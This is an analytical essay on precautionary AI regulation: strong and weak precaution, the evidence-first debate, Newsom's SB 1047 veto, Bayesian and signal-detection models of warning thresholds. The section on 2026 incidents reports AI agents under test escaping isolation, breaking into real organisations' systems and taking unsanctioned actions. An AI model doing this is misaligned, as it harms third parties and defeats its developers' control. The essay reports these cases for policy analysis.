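# Critiques of precautionary AI policy when no concrete warning exists

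## What precaution means and what counts as a warning

Precautionary AI policy is government action against harms from artificial intelligence that may never happen. It includes duties on developers, limits on what they may build, and public spending on preparedness. It draws mostly on environmental law, where the precautionary principle (popularly, "better safe than sorry") goes back to German clean-air rules of the 1970s. In 1987 North Sea countries adopted a version to guide their control of pollutants. Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, count this as the principle's first major appearance in an international treaty. Campaigners later applied it to genetically modified crops, and some legal scholars now apply it to AI.

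Many rules on AI address a danger that somebody can describe, such as a hiring tool that discriminates or a chatbot that leaks medical records. But may a government restrict the development of AI, or spend heavily on preparing for it, when nobody can name the danger? In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, Tokson (2024) imagines leading scientists telling the head of a US agency that a new technology could do enormous harm to civilians. They consider the risk substantial but cannot put a precise number on it. California nearly provided a real case in 2024, when its legislature passed a bill against catastrophic harms from "AI models so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". The phrase comes from a legislative analysis quoted by Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

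### The weak form and the strong form

The weak form of the precautionary principle holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is not by itself a reason to postpone cost-effective protection. Its standard text is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), which covers "threats of serious or irreversible damage" to the environment. A minister would break this rule by delaying a measure because the science is unsettled, but not by delaying it because it costs too much. Turner and Hartzell point out that someone who takes no precautions at all still conforms to the Rio wording, so long as scientific uncertainty is not the excuse.

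Under the strong form of precaution, an activity that might cause serious harm must stop until its proponents show that it is safe. Writers usually cite the Wingspread Statement, which 32 scientists, lawyers and activists agreed on in January 1998 (Science and Environmental Health Network, *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle*, 1998). The statement calls for precautionary measures against threats to health or the environment "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically" and places the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

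The text is milder than its reputation. It never requires the activity to stop, and it asks decision-makers to examine every alternative, including no action. The United Nations' older World Charter for Nature (1982) is plainer, stating that activities "should not proceed" when nobody fully understands their possible adverse effects. How strict the strong form is also depends on how much a proponent has to prove. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* treats it as a misconception that the proof must be absolute; the usual idea is that the proponent must meet a set standard. The strong form works much like the approval of new medicines if a careful firm can meet that standard, but it is a ban if no firm ever could.

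Law professors Cass Sunstein of Harvard and Jonathan Wiener of Duke wrote much of the criticism of the strong form, and critics of precautionary AI policy often draw on their work. Neither opposes precaution itself. In *Precautions & nature*, Sunstein grants that "no reasonable person could object" to the weak versions. He calls the strongest ones incoherent because, in his view, they forbid the very steps they require. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, Sunstein (2024) calls strong protective measures reasonable against catastrophes of unknown probability where waiting to learn would be imprudent, and he includes AI among his examples. Wiener objects that a measure against one risk can create a new or larger one, called a countervailing risk. Yet in *The tragedy of the uncommons*, Wiener (2016) also argues for acting in advance against rare catastrophes, because societies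 get no chance to learn from experience of them. He wants careful analysis first, so that the precaution does not cause another catastrophe.

### Harm, evidence and remedy

The philosopher Neil Manson argued in 2002 that every version of the principle has the same three parts, and Turner and Hartzell build on his analysis. A damage condition sets how bad the possible harm must be, a knowledge condition sets how much evidence must link the activity to that harm, and a remedy follows when both conditions hold. The economist Alan Randall's version, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces, is that if there is evidence stronger than E that an activity poses a threat more serious than T, the response should be more potent than R.

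Rio sets T fairly high, at serious or irreversible damage, and limits the remedy to cost-effective measures. Wingspread sets T at any harm to health or the environment and leaves the remedy as unspecified "precautionary measures". Both accept evidence short of proof but set no minimum. The philosopher Per Sandin adds a fourth dimension, how strongly the principle prescribes action, which *A Precautionary Tale* labels "command". Wingspread is much stronger on this dimension because it calls for action, while Rio only rules out scientific uncertainty as an excuse for delay.

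Druzin and colleagues apply wording close to Rio's to the risk that AI causes human extinction. Experts generally accept that the probability is above zero but disagree about its size. Druzin and colleagues conclude that states have a duty to regulate. Rio's wording alone does not establish that duty, because it only bars states from using uncertainty as a reason to postpone action, so they also rely on the right to life in international human rights law. They concede that lawyers still dispute the precautionary principle's exact legal scope.

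Nobody has found an obviously right value for E. Turner and Hartzell argue that if the slightest indication of harm is enough, every risky activity qualifies, but if the principle requires solid evidence, it no longer applies to the uncertain cases for which its supporters wanted it. The dispute over warnings in AI policy is about how high E should be. Someone who says that governments should wait for a concrete warning is proposing a rather high value.

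### Four grades of knowledge

Sunstein's definitions usefully distinguish how much a government can know about a danger. Under *risk*, both the possible outcomes and their probabilities are known. For example, a bank might run a loan-screening model on a million old applications and find that it wrongly rejects three in every hundred. People may disagree about whether this known error rate is acceptable.

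Under *bounded uncertainty*, regulators know only that a probability lies within a range. A security team might know that a coding assistant will introduce an exploitable flaw into between 1% and 5% of large projects, but not where in that range the true figure falls. A range can be enough for a decision. Sunstein imagines a cybersecurity rule that costs $100 million and brings benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion. Nobody knows how likely the values in between are, but the rule is justified because even the lowest benefit exceeds the cost. The same reasoning can also justify rejecting a restriction. If certain uses of AI cost society $500 million and bring it at least $600 million, a ban is a bad idea whatever the upper figure is.

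Under *Knightian uncertainty*, named after the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished it from risk in 1921, the possible outcomes can be listed but no probabilities can be assigned to them. In Sunstein's AI example, nobody can say whether the chance of horrific harm from the technology within the next 50 years is 10% or 60%. There are no past cases to count, and he doubts that people who treat probability as a degree of belief have any better basis for a figure. Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which more than a third of the researchers who answered thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century as bad as all-out nuclear war, but that result is a count of opinions and doesn't settle the probability. The political theorist Jon Elster gave a more general example: a political scientist could surely produce a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but nobody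 would dream of acting on it.

Sunstein himself thinks the pure case is "pretty rare", since regulators can usually set some limits. Anyone who is confident that the chance of an AI catastrophe lies between, say, 1% and 30% has moved the question back into bounded uncertainty. So the grade to which AI catastrophe belongs is part of the dispute. (Usage varies too. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts the bounded cases as plain uncertainty.)

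Under *ignorance*, we cannot list even the possible outcomes, so an example can only name a broad area where they might arise, such as the effects of generative models once they are established in courts, schools and financial markets. Howell (2024), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, stresses that generative models are complex systems operating within human systems whose mechanisms nobody fully understands. She concludes that rules based on risk management cannot prevent harms that nobody could have foreseen, that some harm is inevitable while society learns, and that rules should apply to particular uses. Kolt (2024) considers similar cases, which he calls "algorithmic black swans", and proposes five principles for regulation that prepares for them. His examples, which include automated manipulation of the information environment and unstable political institutions,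 can already be named, so they are closer to Knightian uncertainty than to ignorance. Still, ignorance alone is not a reason to prefer either Howell's position or Kolt's.

A danger can change grade. Research sometimes turns ignorance into uncertainty and uncertainty into risk, as Sunstein notes.

### Three senses of "no concrete warning"

A concrete warning is a documented harm, a measured dangerous capability or a demonstrated mechanism that points to a specific danger. Someone who says there has been no warning may be denying any one of these, and some of these denials are stronger than others.

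The most common meaning of "no concrete warning" is that no harm has occurred. For instance, nobody has documented an epidemic started with an AI system's help. Harm is the most persuasive warning, but it is also the most dangerous one to wait for. By the time scientists had established the link between asbestos and lung disease, it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

Someone who says there is no concrete warning may also mean that nobody has measured a dangerous capability. Testers can find that a model writes working attack code, or gives useful help with a pathogen, before any user has done harm with it. If they find no such capability, how much that shows depends on how thoroughly they searched, and nobody can test a model that does not exist yet.

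The third possibility is that nobody has shown a mechanism, a process that would produce the harm. If an experiment showed that a certain kind of training reward teaches a model to deceive the people who check its work, that would demonstrate a mechanism even if the model were far too weak to hurt anyone. Conversely, a model may have the skill to damage a power grid while nobody knows of any process that would lead it to do so unprompted.

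The claim "there is no warning" can thus be true in one sense and false in another, and its truth also depends on the danger. By late 2026, AI systems had measured capabilities for autonomous hacking, and such hacking had caused documented harm in incidents that year. There was no documented case of a permanent loss of human control over AI. A single verdict on "AI risk" would obscure this difference, so each danger has to be assessed separately.

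Expert alarm is not a concrete warning by this definition, however many experts share it, but it can still matter. The philosopher David Resnik argues that governments should take reasonable measures against threats that are serious and plausible. He counts a threat as plausible if scientific arguments support it, for example from analogy or precedent, even if it is not probable. Much of the case for extinction risk from AI is of this kind, stronger than guesswork but short of demonstration. According to Druzin and colleagues, most of the experts who raise this risk do not claim that its probability is high; they say that the probability is unclear and that nobody can dismiss the risk.

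Having no warning of a risk is also different from having no estimate of its probability. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a large asteroid strike even though no city has ever suffered one. Researchers can demonstrate a mechanism in a laboratory without knowing how often it will operate outside it.

### From disclosure to moratorium

The remedy can be almost anything. Manson's examples range from funding research on alternatives to ending the activity. Proposals for AI vary in severity, and four levels recur.

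| Measure | What the developer must do | What stays lawful in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Report facts about its models and safety procedures | Development and release |
| Testing | Run specified tests, or let outsiders run them | Development, and release after the tests |
| Licensing | Show that a system meets a safety standard and obtain permission | Only what the licence covers |
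| Moratorium | Stop the work that the order covers | Everything outside the order |

A single law can fall at several points on the scale of severity. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets duties according to the level of risk and bans systems whose risk it classes as unacceptable. An open letter in March 2023 asked for a six-month pause in AI development, a measure at the severe end of the scale, but no pause followed. Public spending on preparedness forbids nothing, so it falls outside this scale.

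Disclosure and testing requirements fit the weak form if their benefits justify the burden. The strong form begins with licensing, because the developer must then show that its product is safe. One practical advantage is that this gives the developer a reason to investigate the product's risks, which it may prefer not to do if the product is presumed safe until someone proves otherwise. A moratorium on the whole activity, imposed without identifying a danger or weighing the trade-offs, is blanket precaution, the target of most of the criticism.

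The amount of evidence a measure needs should depend on the kind of remedy as well as the severity of the threat. Randall argues that the evidence standard can be lower when the remedy is likely to produce evidence about the threat. On that reasoning, mandatory testing requires less warning than a moratorium, since regulators can learn from tests about the models that worry them. A moratorium can allow time to study existing systems, but it can't produce test results for models that are never built.

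## Whether the absence of a warning is a reason to wait

Many critics of precautionary AI policy object to regulating before the evidence is in, not to regulation itself. This position became popular in 2024 under the name "evidence-based AI policy". Its supporters fear that laws based on imagined dangers will target the wrong thing, and they expect better evidence to arrive. Whether waiting is wise depends on how much harm the delay could do and on how likely it is that somebody would have noticed the danger by now if it were real.

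### The case for evidence first

In September 2024, while Governor Newsom was considering California's bill SB 1047, seventeen academics set out the position in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2024). They started from the premise that scientific understanding of AI risks is quite limited, and added that a major law may do more harm than good if legislators do not clearly understand the risk it addresses. They concluded that "highly committal" policy should meet "a high evidentiary standard".

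They were not asking governments to do nothing. They thought much more powerful and risky models were likely in the near future, and they wanted an early-warning system that would combine laboratory tests with reports of real misuse. They also wanted researchers to study marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what people can already do with older tools such as search engines. For example, a chatbot that repeats alarming instructions has a low marginal risk if anyone can find those instructions online.

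The most useful idea from Bommasani and colleagues is probably a blueprint that pairs conditions with responses in advance. Someone who expects AI-designed pathogens within two years and someone who thinks they are a fantasy can still agree on what a government should do if a model passes a particular test. A weakness of the proposal is that it never defines "highly committal". Most real bills fall between a moratorium, which surely qualifies, and a registry of capable models, which presumably does not, since Bommasani and colleagues suggest one themselves.

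An enlarged group of twenty authors published a later version in the journal *Science* in July 2025. They dropped the sentence about a high evidentiary standard and warned that tobacco and fossil fuel companies had exploited scientific uncertainty to delay regulation. They told policymakers not to "remain idle" while evidence was short, and recommended incentives for testing models before release, mandatory disclosure of safety practices, monitoring of harms after release, and legal protection for outside researchers who test models in good faith. They thus treated a shortage of evidence as a reason to pass laws that would help produce it.

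### Newsom's veto

SB 1047 would have required developers of advanced models to submit safety plans to the state attorney general and to be able to switch off models under their direct control. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), the attorney general could have held a developer liable if such a model caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

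Governor Newsom had mixed reasons for vetoing SB 1047, though people on both sides have treated the veto as a demand to wait for evidence. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with the bill's author that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before protecting the public, and he rejected the view that there was no problem to solve. He mainly objected that the bill chose which models to regulate by their cost and the amount of computation used to train them. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, while a large model would face strict standards even for the most basic functions. He could have made this objection to the bill's design even if the evidence of danger had been overwhelming.

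Newsom also wanted any framework to rest on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities, and he asked three AI experts to help produce it. Taken literally, this standard is fairly permissive, because a trajectory is a trend that analysts project forward, and a rising trend in measured capabilities could justify a rule before anyone came to harm. But he also praised work on "demonstrable risks" and contrasted SB 1047 with bills on "specific, known risks", which sounds much more like a request for a concrete warning. Orrick's *California Gov. Newsom Vetoes Controversial Frontier AI Bill* (2024) counts 17 bills on generative AI that he signed in the 30 days before the veto, on subjects such as election deepfakes and watermarks.

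State Senator Scott Wiener (not the law professor Jonathan Wiener), who wrote SB 1047, rejected the suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis. In a California State Senate press release, he pointed out that the companies building advanced models themselves acknowledge that the risks are real and growing. This fairly answers anyone who thinks the danger is imaginary. But it doesn't address Newsom's point about thresholds, and a company's acknowledgement is still expert opinion, not a concrete warning.

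### Can forecasts fill the gap?

Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), one of whom also signed the 2024 proposal, argue that governments should not rely on probabilities when nobody can point to a warning. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they claim that there are only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic, and that each fails for human extinction caused by AI.

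Forecasters have to rely on personal judgement to estimate the probability of extinction by AI. No past events are similar enough to count, as car insurers count accidents. Nor is there a theory of technological progress and its governance from which to deduce the probability, as astronomers partly do for asteroids. Forecasters' judgements differ widely. In a forecasting tournament held in late 2022, the middle half of AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%. The median was 3% for the AI experts and 0.38% for the specialist forecasters. Few participants changed their minds, though they had months to persuade each other.

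A government also cannot simply trust whichever forecaster has the best record. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. The first reports it accurately. The second does the same but never goes below 1%, and so overstates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Showing that the first is better would take about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score and about a trillion under the Brier score, two common measures of forecast accuracy. A forecaster could therefore have an excellent record on elections and wars and still exaggerate the risk of every remote catastrophe without anyone being able to tell.

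Narayanan and Kapoor base their conclusion on a principle of liberal politics as well as on statistics. They argue that a state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so those who want restrictions must justify their risk estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore oppose restricting AI development, but favour policies that would help across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible.

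The statistical part of this is persuasive, at least for extinction, but an unreliable estimate doesn't mean the risk is low. If nobody can say whether the risk is 0.01% or 10%, the uncertainty undermines confident reassurance as much as alarm. A reader commenting on the essay pointed out that Narayanan and Kapoor also say restricting AI development is likely to increase the risk of extinction, which is a confident claim about something they consider nearly impossible to estimate. They promise to defend that claim in a later essay. The political principle is more convincing, though it is a much stronger objection to a ban or a moratorium than to public spending or a duty to disclose test results, which restrict freedom very little. Later sections take up the separate problem of how to choose when no probability is available at all.

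### Evidence that waiting will not produce

One obvious objection to waiting for evidence is that it may not come. In 2024 the newsletter Transformer complained that calls for evidence-based policy implied, usually without saying so, that governments should ignore catastrophic risks until they knew more. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) develop this objection most fully in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They accept that evidence is indispensable but argue that the evidence available at any moment is a skewed sample of what there is to know.

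Part of the skew comes from what companies choose to reveal. Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes threatened users after its release in 2023. The company fixed the problem but never published an account of what had gone wrong, so other researchers could not learn from it. Some effects are also much easier to measure than others. A tester can quickly find out whether a model makes openly hostile remarks about an ethnic group, but subtle bias in its associations is harder to detect and can survive training that removes the hostile remarks. Unprecedented failures leave no record until they happen. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, had flown successfully nine times before it was destroyed in 1986.

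Casper and colleagues also compare requests for more evidence with the tactics of the tobacco industry, and they complain that the 2024 proposal did not list commercial affiliations held by five of its authors, though the *Science* version does list outside affiliations. A bad motive for requesting evidence does not make the request wrong. (A section below covers industry influence over rules.) The tobacco comparison also has limits. AI Frontiers' *Smokescreen*, which largely sides with Casper and colleagues, concedes that some leading figures in AI publicise the dangers of their own products, although it adds that they may have selfish reasons.

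In the most important part of their reply, Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of rule. *Substantive* regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, for example by banning a use. *Process* regulation governs how they go about it, for example by requiring them to register a model or report an accident. Casper and colleagues accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason, though not always a decisive one, to postpone substantive rules. But they argue that it makes process rules more necessary. They list fifteen of these, including risk assessments by outsiders, whistleblower protection and incident reports. By their count in February 2025, the United States and the United Kingdom each had one of the fifteen fully in place, a government AI institute, while the European Union had nine.

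The distinction also answers part of Newsom's complaint about size thresholds. Cost and computing power are poor proxies for danger, as Casper and colleagues admit. But if the rule only requires registration, a badly placed threshold means that some harmless firms fill in unnecessary forms. They call this burden "practically negligible" beside the risks. That is plausible for registration but less obviously true of the whole list, which includes mandatory outside assessments and a power for courts to compare one developer's paperwork with another's.

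The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Bommasani and colleagues want strong evidence before highly committal policy, while Casper and colleagues want process rules now and are willing to postpone some other rules. By 2025 both groups were recommending mandatory disclosure. They still disagree about substantive rules against dangers that have given no warning, and neither group has shown that waiting to adopt such rules is generally right or wrong.

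The *International AI Safety Report*, which more than a hundred independent experts helped to prepare, describes an "evidence dilemma". According to its 2026 edition, AI systems are improving quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. A government that acts early may impose useless or unnecessary measures, and one that waits may leave the public exposed. The law firm Wiggin's summary says the report considers it plausible that progress up to 2030 will stall, continue at its present rate or accelerate dramatically. The dilemma is sharpest if progress accelerates, because evidence would then go out of date soonest. The report does not resolve the dilemma and makes no specific policy recommendations, according to the Australian Department of Industry's page *International AI safety report 2026*.

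### When silence is informative

The absence of a warning is evidence against a danger whenever the danger, if real, would have had some chance of producing one. The common saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence is therefore false as a rule of probability. The absence is stronger evidence when that chance was larger.

Suppose we initially think a technology has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and that dangerous technologies produce a warning 90% of the time while harmless ones never do. Out of a thousand such technologies, 200 would be dangerous, and 180 of those would produce a warning. The other 20 would not, and neither would the 800 harmless ones. The probability that a technology is dangerous given no warning is therefore 20 out of 820, or about 2.4%, so someone who was initially worried has good reason to relax if no warning appears.

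If a real danger would show itself only 20% of the time, just 40 of the dangerous technologies give a warning and 160 stay silent. The probability of danger after silence is then 160 out of 960, or about 17%, barely below the starting figure. In general, with a prior probability *p* and a chance *s* that a real danger would have shown itself, the probability after silence is

*p*(1 − *s*) / (1 − *ps*).

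Anyone who argues from the lack of a warning is therefore assuming some value of *s*, and it is reasonable to ask what value. The Challenger case shows how easily people can overestimate it. A fault that destroys one flight in ten has a 39% chance of staying hidden through nine flights, and one that destroys one flight in a hundred has a 91% chance.

For AI, *s* varies from danger to danger. Discrimination by a widely used hiring tool should show up in the tool's own records, so a careful audit that finds none is quite reassuring. Very few people would attempt an attack with an AI-designed pathogen in any given year, so a few years without one are weak evidence that the tools could not help them. For a danger that would arise only in systems more capable than any yet built, *s* is close to zero, so the absence of a warning now is almost no evidence that the danger isn't real.

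Companies' willingness to speak up also matters. Casper and colleagues quote standard legal advice that warns firms against writing down dangers they notice, because an opposing lawyer may later use the documents in court. A company that follows this advice lowers *s* for everyone else. Reporting duties and whistleblower protections raise *s*, so the public can take some reassurance from the absence of a warning. I think this is a better argument for process rules than the claim that they cost almost nothing.

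This argument does not justify permanent alarm, however. If a danger would rarely produce a warning, the absence of one barely changes the estimate of its probability, so a low estimate stays low. Starting from 1% instead of 20%, the estimate falls to about 0.8%. The claim that a danger would never show itself in advance can also be used to protect a favourite fear. Anyone who makes that claim should say what evidence would count against the fear, and if nothing would, critics are entitled to give it little weight.

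### How much evidence should trigger action

Whether to act on a risk depends on how bad the outcome would be as well as how likely it is. A 2.4% chance of a bad meal hardly matters, but few people would board a plane with a 2.4% chance of crashing. In signal detection theory, a statistical method for deciding when to act on noisy evidence, the decision also depends on how bad each of two possible mistakes would be: acting against a danger that isn't real (a false alarm) and failing to act against one that is (a miss).

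The method summarises the evidence in a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing that evidence if the danger is real, divided by the probability of seeing it if the danger is not. A ratio of 9 strongly favours danger, a ratio of 0.1 strongly favours safety, and a ratio of 1 favours neither. To minimise the expected cost of mistakes, a regulator should intervene when

likelihood ratio > (1 − *p*) · *C*<sub>F</sub> / (*p* · *C*<sub>M</sub>),

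where *p* is the probability of harm before the evidence comes in, *C*<sub>F</sub> is the cost of a false alarm and *C*<sub>M</sub> is the cost of a miss. The right-hand side is the threshold. It falls when harm is more probable or a miss more costly, and it rises when a false alarm is more costly.

When the evidence looks the same whether or not the danger is real, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the decision depends on the prior probability and the losses from a miss and a false alarm. Suppose *p* = 2%, a miss causes a loss of 1,000 units, and a false alarm causes a loss of 10. The threshold is (0.98 × 10) / (0.02 × 1,000) = 0.49. Since 1 exceeds 0.49, the regulator should intervene without any warning. If a miss causes a loss of only 400, the threshold rises to 1.225 and the regulator should wait until some evidence points towards danger. If a less burdensome measure then reduces the loss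 from a false alarm from 10 to 1, the threshold drops to about 0.12, and the regulator should again intervene without a warning.

The same rule applies to the absence of a warning. If a real danger would produce a warning 90% of the time and there are no false warnings, the absence of one has a likelihood ratio of 0.1. If it would produce a warning 20% of the time, the ratio is 0.8. The table applies both ratios to the three cases, assuming the 2% was set before anyone took the lack of warning into account.

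| Cost of a miss | Cost of a false alarm | Threshold | No signal (ratio 1) | Weak silence (0.8) | Strong silence (0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.49 | Intervene | Intervene | Hold back |
| 400 | 10 | 1.225 | Hold back | Hold back | Hold back |
| 400 | 1 | 0.12 | Intervene | Intervene | Hold back |

Strong silence rules out intervention in every row, even with the cheap measure, though only narrowly. The critics' case is strongest here, because waiting is right when people have searched hard and a real danger would very probably have appeared. Weak silence does not change the verdict in any row.

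*C*<sub>M</sub> is the loss that the measure would actually prevent, which may be much less than the size of the catastrophe. If a disaster would cause 1,000 units of loss and the measure would still leave 600, *C*<sub>M</sub> is only 400. The change from the first row to the second might therefore reflect a smaller danger or merely a less effective law. Any countervailing risk also counts against the measure, since society bears that risk whether or not the original danger was real. The calculation can therefore be done only for a particular measure, not for "precaution" in general.

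Real evidence is usually informative but inconclusive. Suppose a test gives harmless systems an average score of 0 and dangerous ones an average of 1, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group, so the scores overlap heavily. At the threshold of 0.49, the regulator should act on any score above about −0.2, which catches 89% of dangerous systems but also stops 58% of harmless ones. At the threshold of 1.225, the cut-off rises to about 0.7, and the figures fall to 62% and 24%. A better test would separate the groups and reduce both kinds of mistake, so spending money on testing can be more useful than arguing about where to put the cut-off.

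If missing a danger is much worse than a false alarm, or the reverse, the threshold for acting moves so far that hardly any test result would change the decision. If misses are much worse, the model reproduces the weak form of the precautionary principle. If false alarms are, it reproduces the "innovation principle" that some industry groups prefer, under which a regulator lets a promising technology proceed despite unsettled science. Both principles can be correct, for different measures and different dangers. Between these extremes, the regulator should watch and wait for results. The strong form of the precautionary principle fits the model badly, because refusing to trade safety against anything else in effect treats a miss as infinitely bad, which sets the threshold at zero whatever the evidence.

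The model also helps explain why arguments about AI polarise so easily. People who do not trust the tests will treat every result as having a likelihood ratio of 1, so their decision depends only on the prior and the costs. A small difference in either can put two such people on opposite sides of the threshold, and no experiment could resolve their disagreement.

The rule's weakness is that its inputs can be hard to estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor would deny that anyone can supply *p* for extinction, and the costs are nearly as hard to determine for a general-purpose model, which people may use in ways nobody foresaw. The rule is easier to apply to something narrow, such as a medical device that uses AI. For a danger like the loss of human control, it is mainly useful for working out what someone would have to believe to support or oppose a measure. In the second row of the table, for instance,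 an opponent has to believe that the probability of harm is below about 2.4%, the point at which the threshold equals 1.

### What the incidents of 2026 are evidence of

The *Science* version, published in July 2025, still listed AI-assisted hacking among the risks with only partial evidence. A year later, AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, had broken into real organisations while their developers were testing them. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that several of its models had got around the controls meant to isolate them and had compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot". Anthropic has disclosed at least four cases in which its models hacked outside systems.

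Testers outside the companies saw similar behaviour. In August, *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that British government researchers had recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI agents, some involving real external systems.

 

The count shows that the behaviour is possible and that it affected outsiders. Muncaster (2026), in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, described attacks on "real people and organizations". The count does not measure how often models misbehave in ordinary use, because the researchers ran these tests under permissive conditions.

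These incidents are a concrete warning about autonomous hacking, but the mechanism is less clear because the cases differed. In TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*, a manager at the security firm Forescout distinguishes between models that exploited weaknesses to escape isolation and models that reached the internet through a configuration error after testers had told them they were in a simulation. The first kind is evidence that an agent may pursue its task past a boundary its developers set, while the second is mainly evidence of careless testing.

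In October, India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, said that AI models under test had entered the live systems of Indian organisations and read confidential records. According to The Straits Times' *Rogue AI agents broke into Indian firms’ live systems, government says* (2026), none of the victims noticed, and the AI companies voluntarily reported every intrusion. Without those reports, the intrusions would not have appeared in the public record. The absence of reports from potential victims was therefore poor evidence of safety, and these cases do not show how many intrusions both victims and developers missed.

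The incidents are much weaker evidence about other dangers. They are no evidence that AI can help someone make a pathogen, and they do not show that people could permanently lose control of an AI system, since the developers identified the activity and could stop the tests. They may justify a somewhat higher estimate of the risk of losing control, because agents are more likely to overstep their limits if AI is difficult to control, but how much higher is a matter of judgement. The incidents also do not provide the past cases that Narayanan and Kapoor found missing for extinction.

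Governments could learn too narrow a lesson from the events of 2026. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, warn against the "Lucretius problem", the tendency to infer future risks only from past experience. They divide possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined and those that no one has. A government that responded to 2026 by guarding only against hacking agents would cover only the first group.

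Carpenter and colleagues propose that one team write detailed scenarios and a separate team of insurance underwriters estimate the probability and cost of each. American insurers already do something similar for terrorism, and in one official exercise they had to estimate their losses from a hypothetical radioactive car bomb in Atlanta. Carpenter and colleagues argue that the method could restrain panic as well as complacency, because underwriters would give little weight to an implausible scenario once it was written out in detail. They support this argument with a mathematical model, though, and the underwriters' probabilities for AI would still be judgements about events without precedent.

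## The objection that the precautionary principle contradicts itself

A regulator who follows the strong form of the precautionary principle stops an activity because of a plausible danger, without weighing the harm of stopping a safe activity against the harm of allowing a dangerous one. The best-known objection is that nobody can obey this rule, because stopping an activity may also cause serious harm.

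Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, argued that the strong form of the precautionary principle leads regulators "in no direction at all", rather than in the wrong one. He developed the argument in his book *Laws of Fear* (2005) and, in its closing pages, *A Concluding Note* (2005), called the demand for aggressive regulation of unlikely risks "literally incoherent". He was not arguing against precaution as such, and neither was Jonathan Wiener, whom Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, credits with a similar emphasis on the range of risks at stake.

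### The argument step by step

Sunstein's reasoning has four premises and a conclusion.

1. The strong form forbids any option that might cause serious harm, unless somebody has shown that the option is safe.
2. Allowing a risky activity might cause serious harm.
3. Restricting the activity might also cause serious harm.
4. Nobody can show that either option is safe.
5. The strong form therefore forbids both options. It also forbids doing nothing, because a government that does nothing allows the activity.

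"Might" sets a low bar. Sunstein requires some scientific plausibility, so one person's alarm is not enough, but speculative evidence is. He then applies the same standard to the harms of regulation. A restriction can deprive people of benefits, as when slow approval keeps a useful drug from patients. It can push them towards a substitute with its own dangers, as when a country gives up nuclear power and burns more coal. It can also cost so much that people become poorer and therefore less healthy. Sunstein does not have to prove that these harms will happen, since supporters of the strong form do not have to prove the original danger.

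One of Sunstein's cases is a US government proposal to lower the limit on arsenic in drinking water from 50 parts per billion to 10. In the worst case, the old limit might cause more than 100 deaths a year. The new one would cost over $200 million a year, and the most pessimistic estimate Sunstein cites is that every $7 million of regulatory spending leads to one death, so the new limit might cause nearly 30 deaths a year. Either limit might cause deaths, so the strong form of the principle, as he defines it, forbids both.

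Premise 1 is the most open to challenge. The usual texts refer to an "activity" and its proponent, which suggests a company with a new product, not a ministry with a new rule. If the principle applies only to companies, it no longer contradicts itself, because it only requires the government to restrict the product. But then a possible death counts if it is caused by the product but not if it is caused by a ban, and that difference needs a justification.

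Some philosophers have tried to base one on the common view that doing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. Steel, who otherwise defends the principle, thinks this attempt fails (*Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, 2015). A regulation is something the government does, so the duty not to cause harm counts against a harmful regulation, while the argument for regulating rests on the supposedly weaker duty to protect people. So I think Sunstein's first premise is fair, even if it goes beyond the wording of the texts.

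### A moratorium and a pandemic

Suppose a government is considering a moratorium on training AI models more capable than today's. Supporters of the moratorium fear that such a model could escape human control and cause a disaster. Opponents reply that such a model might help scientists design a vaccine in time to stop a pandemic. Researchers already use AI to design proteins, so this claim is at least plausible. Both sides can appeal to precaution, since *Science for Pandemic Preparedness* proposes a precautionary framework for pandemics.

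| Option | Serious harm it might cause |
|---|---|
| Allow training | A disaster caused by a later model |
| Impose a moratorium | A pandemic that a later model would have helped to stop |
| Exempt medical models from the moratorium | Misuse of a medical model to design a pathogen |
| Postpone the decision | The same as allowing training, since training continues |

The strong form of the precautionary principle would require a developer to show that no later model will cause a disaster, and a supporter of the moratorium to show that there will be no pandemic a later model could have stopped. Neither can do so, so the strong form rules out training, the moratorium, and the compromise between them.

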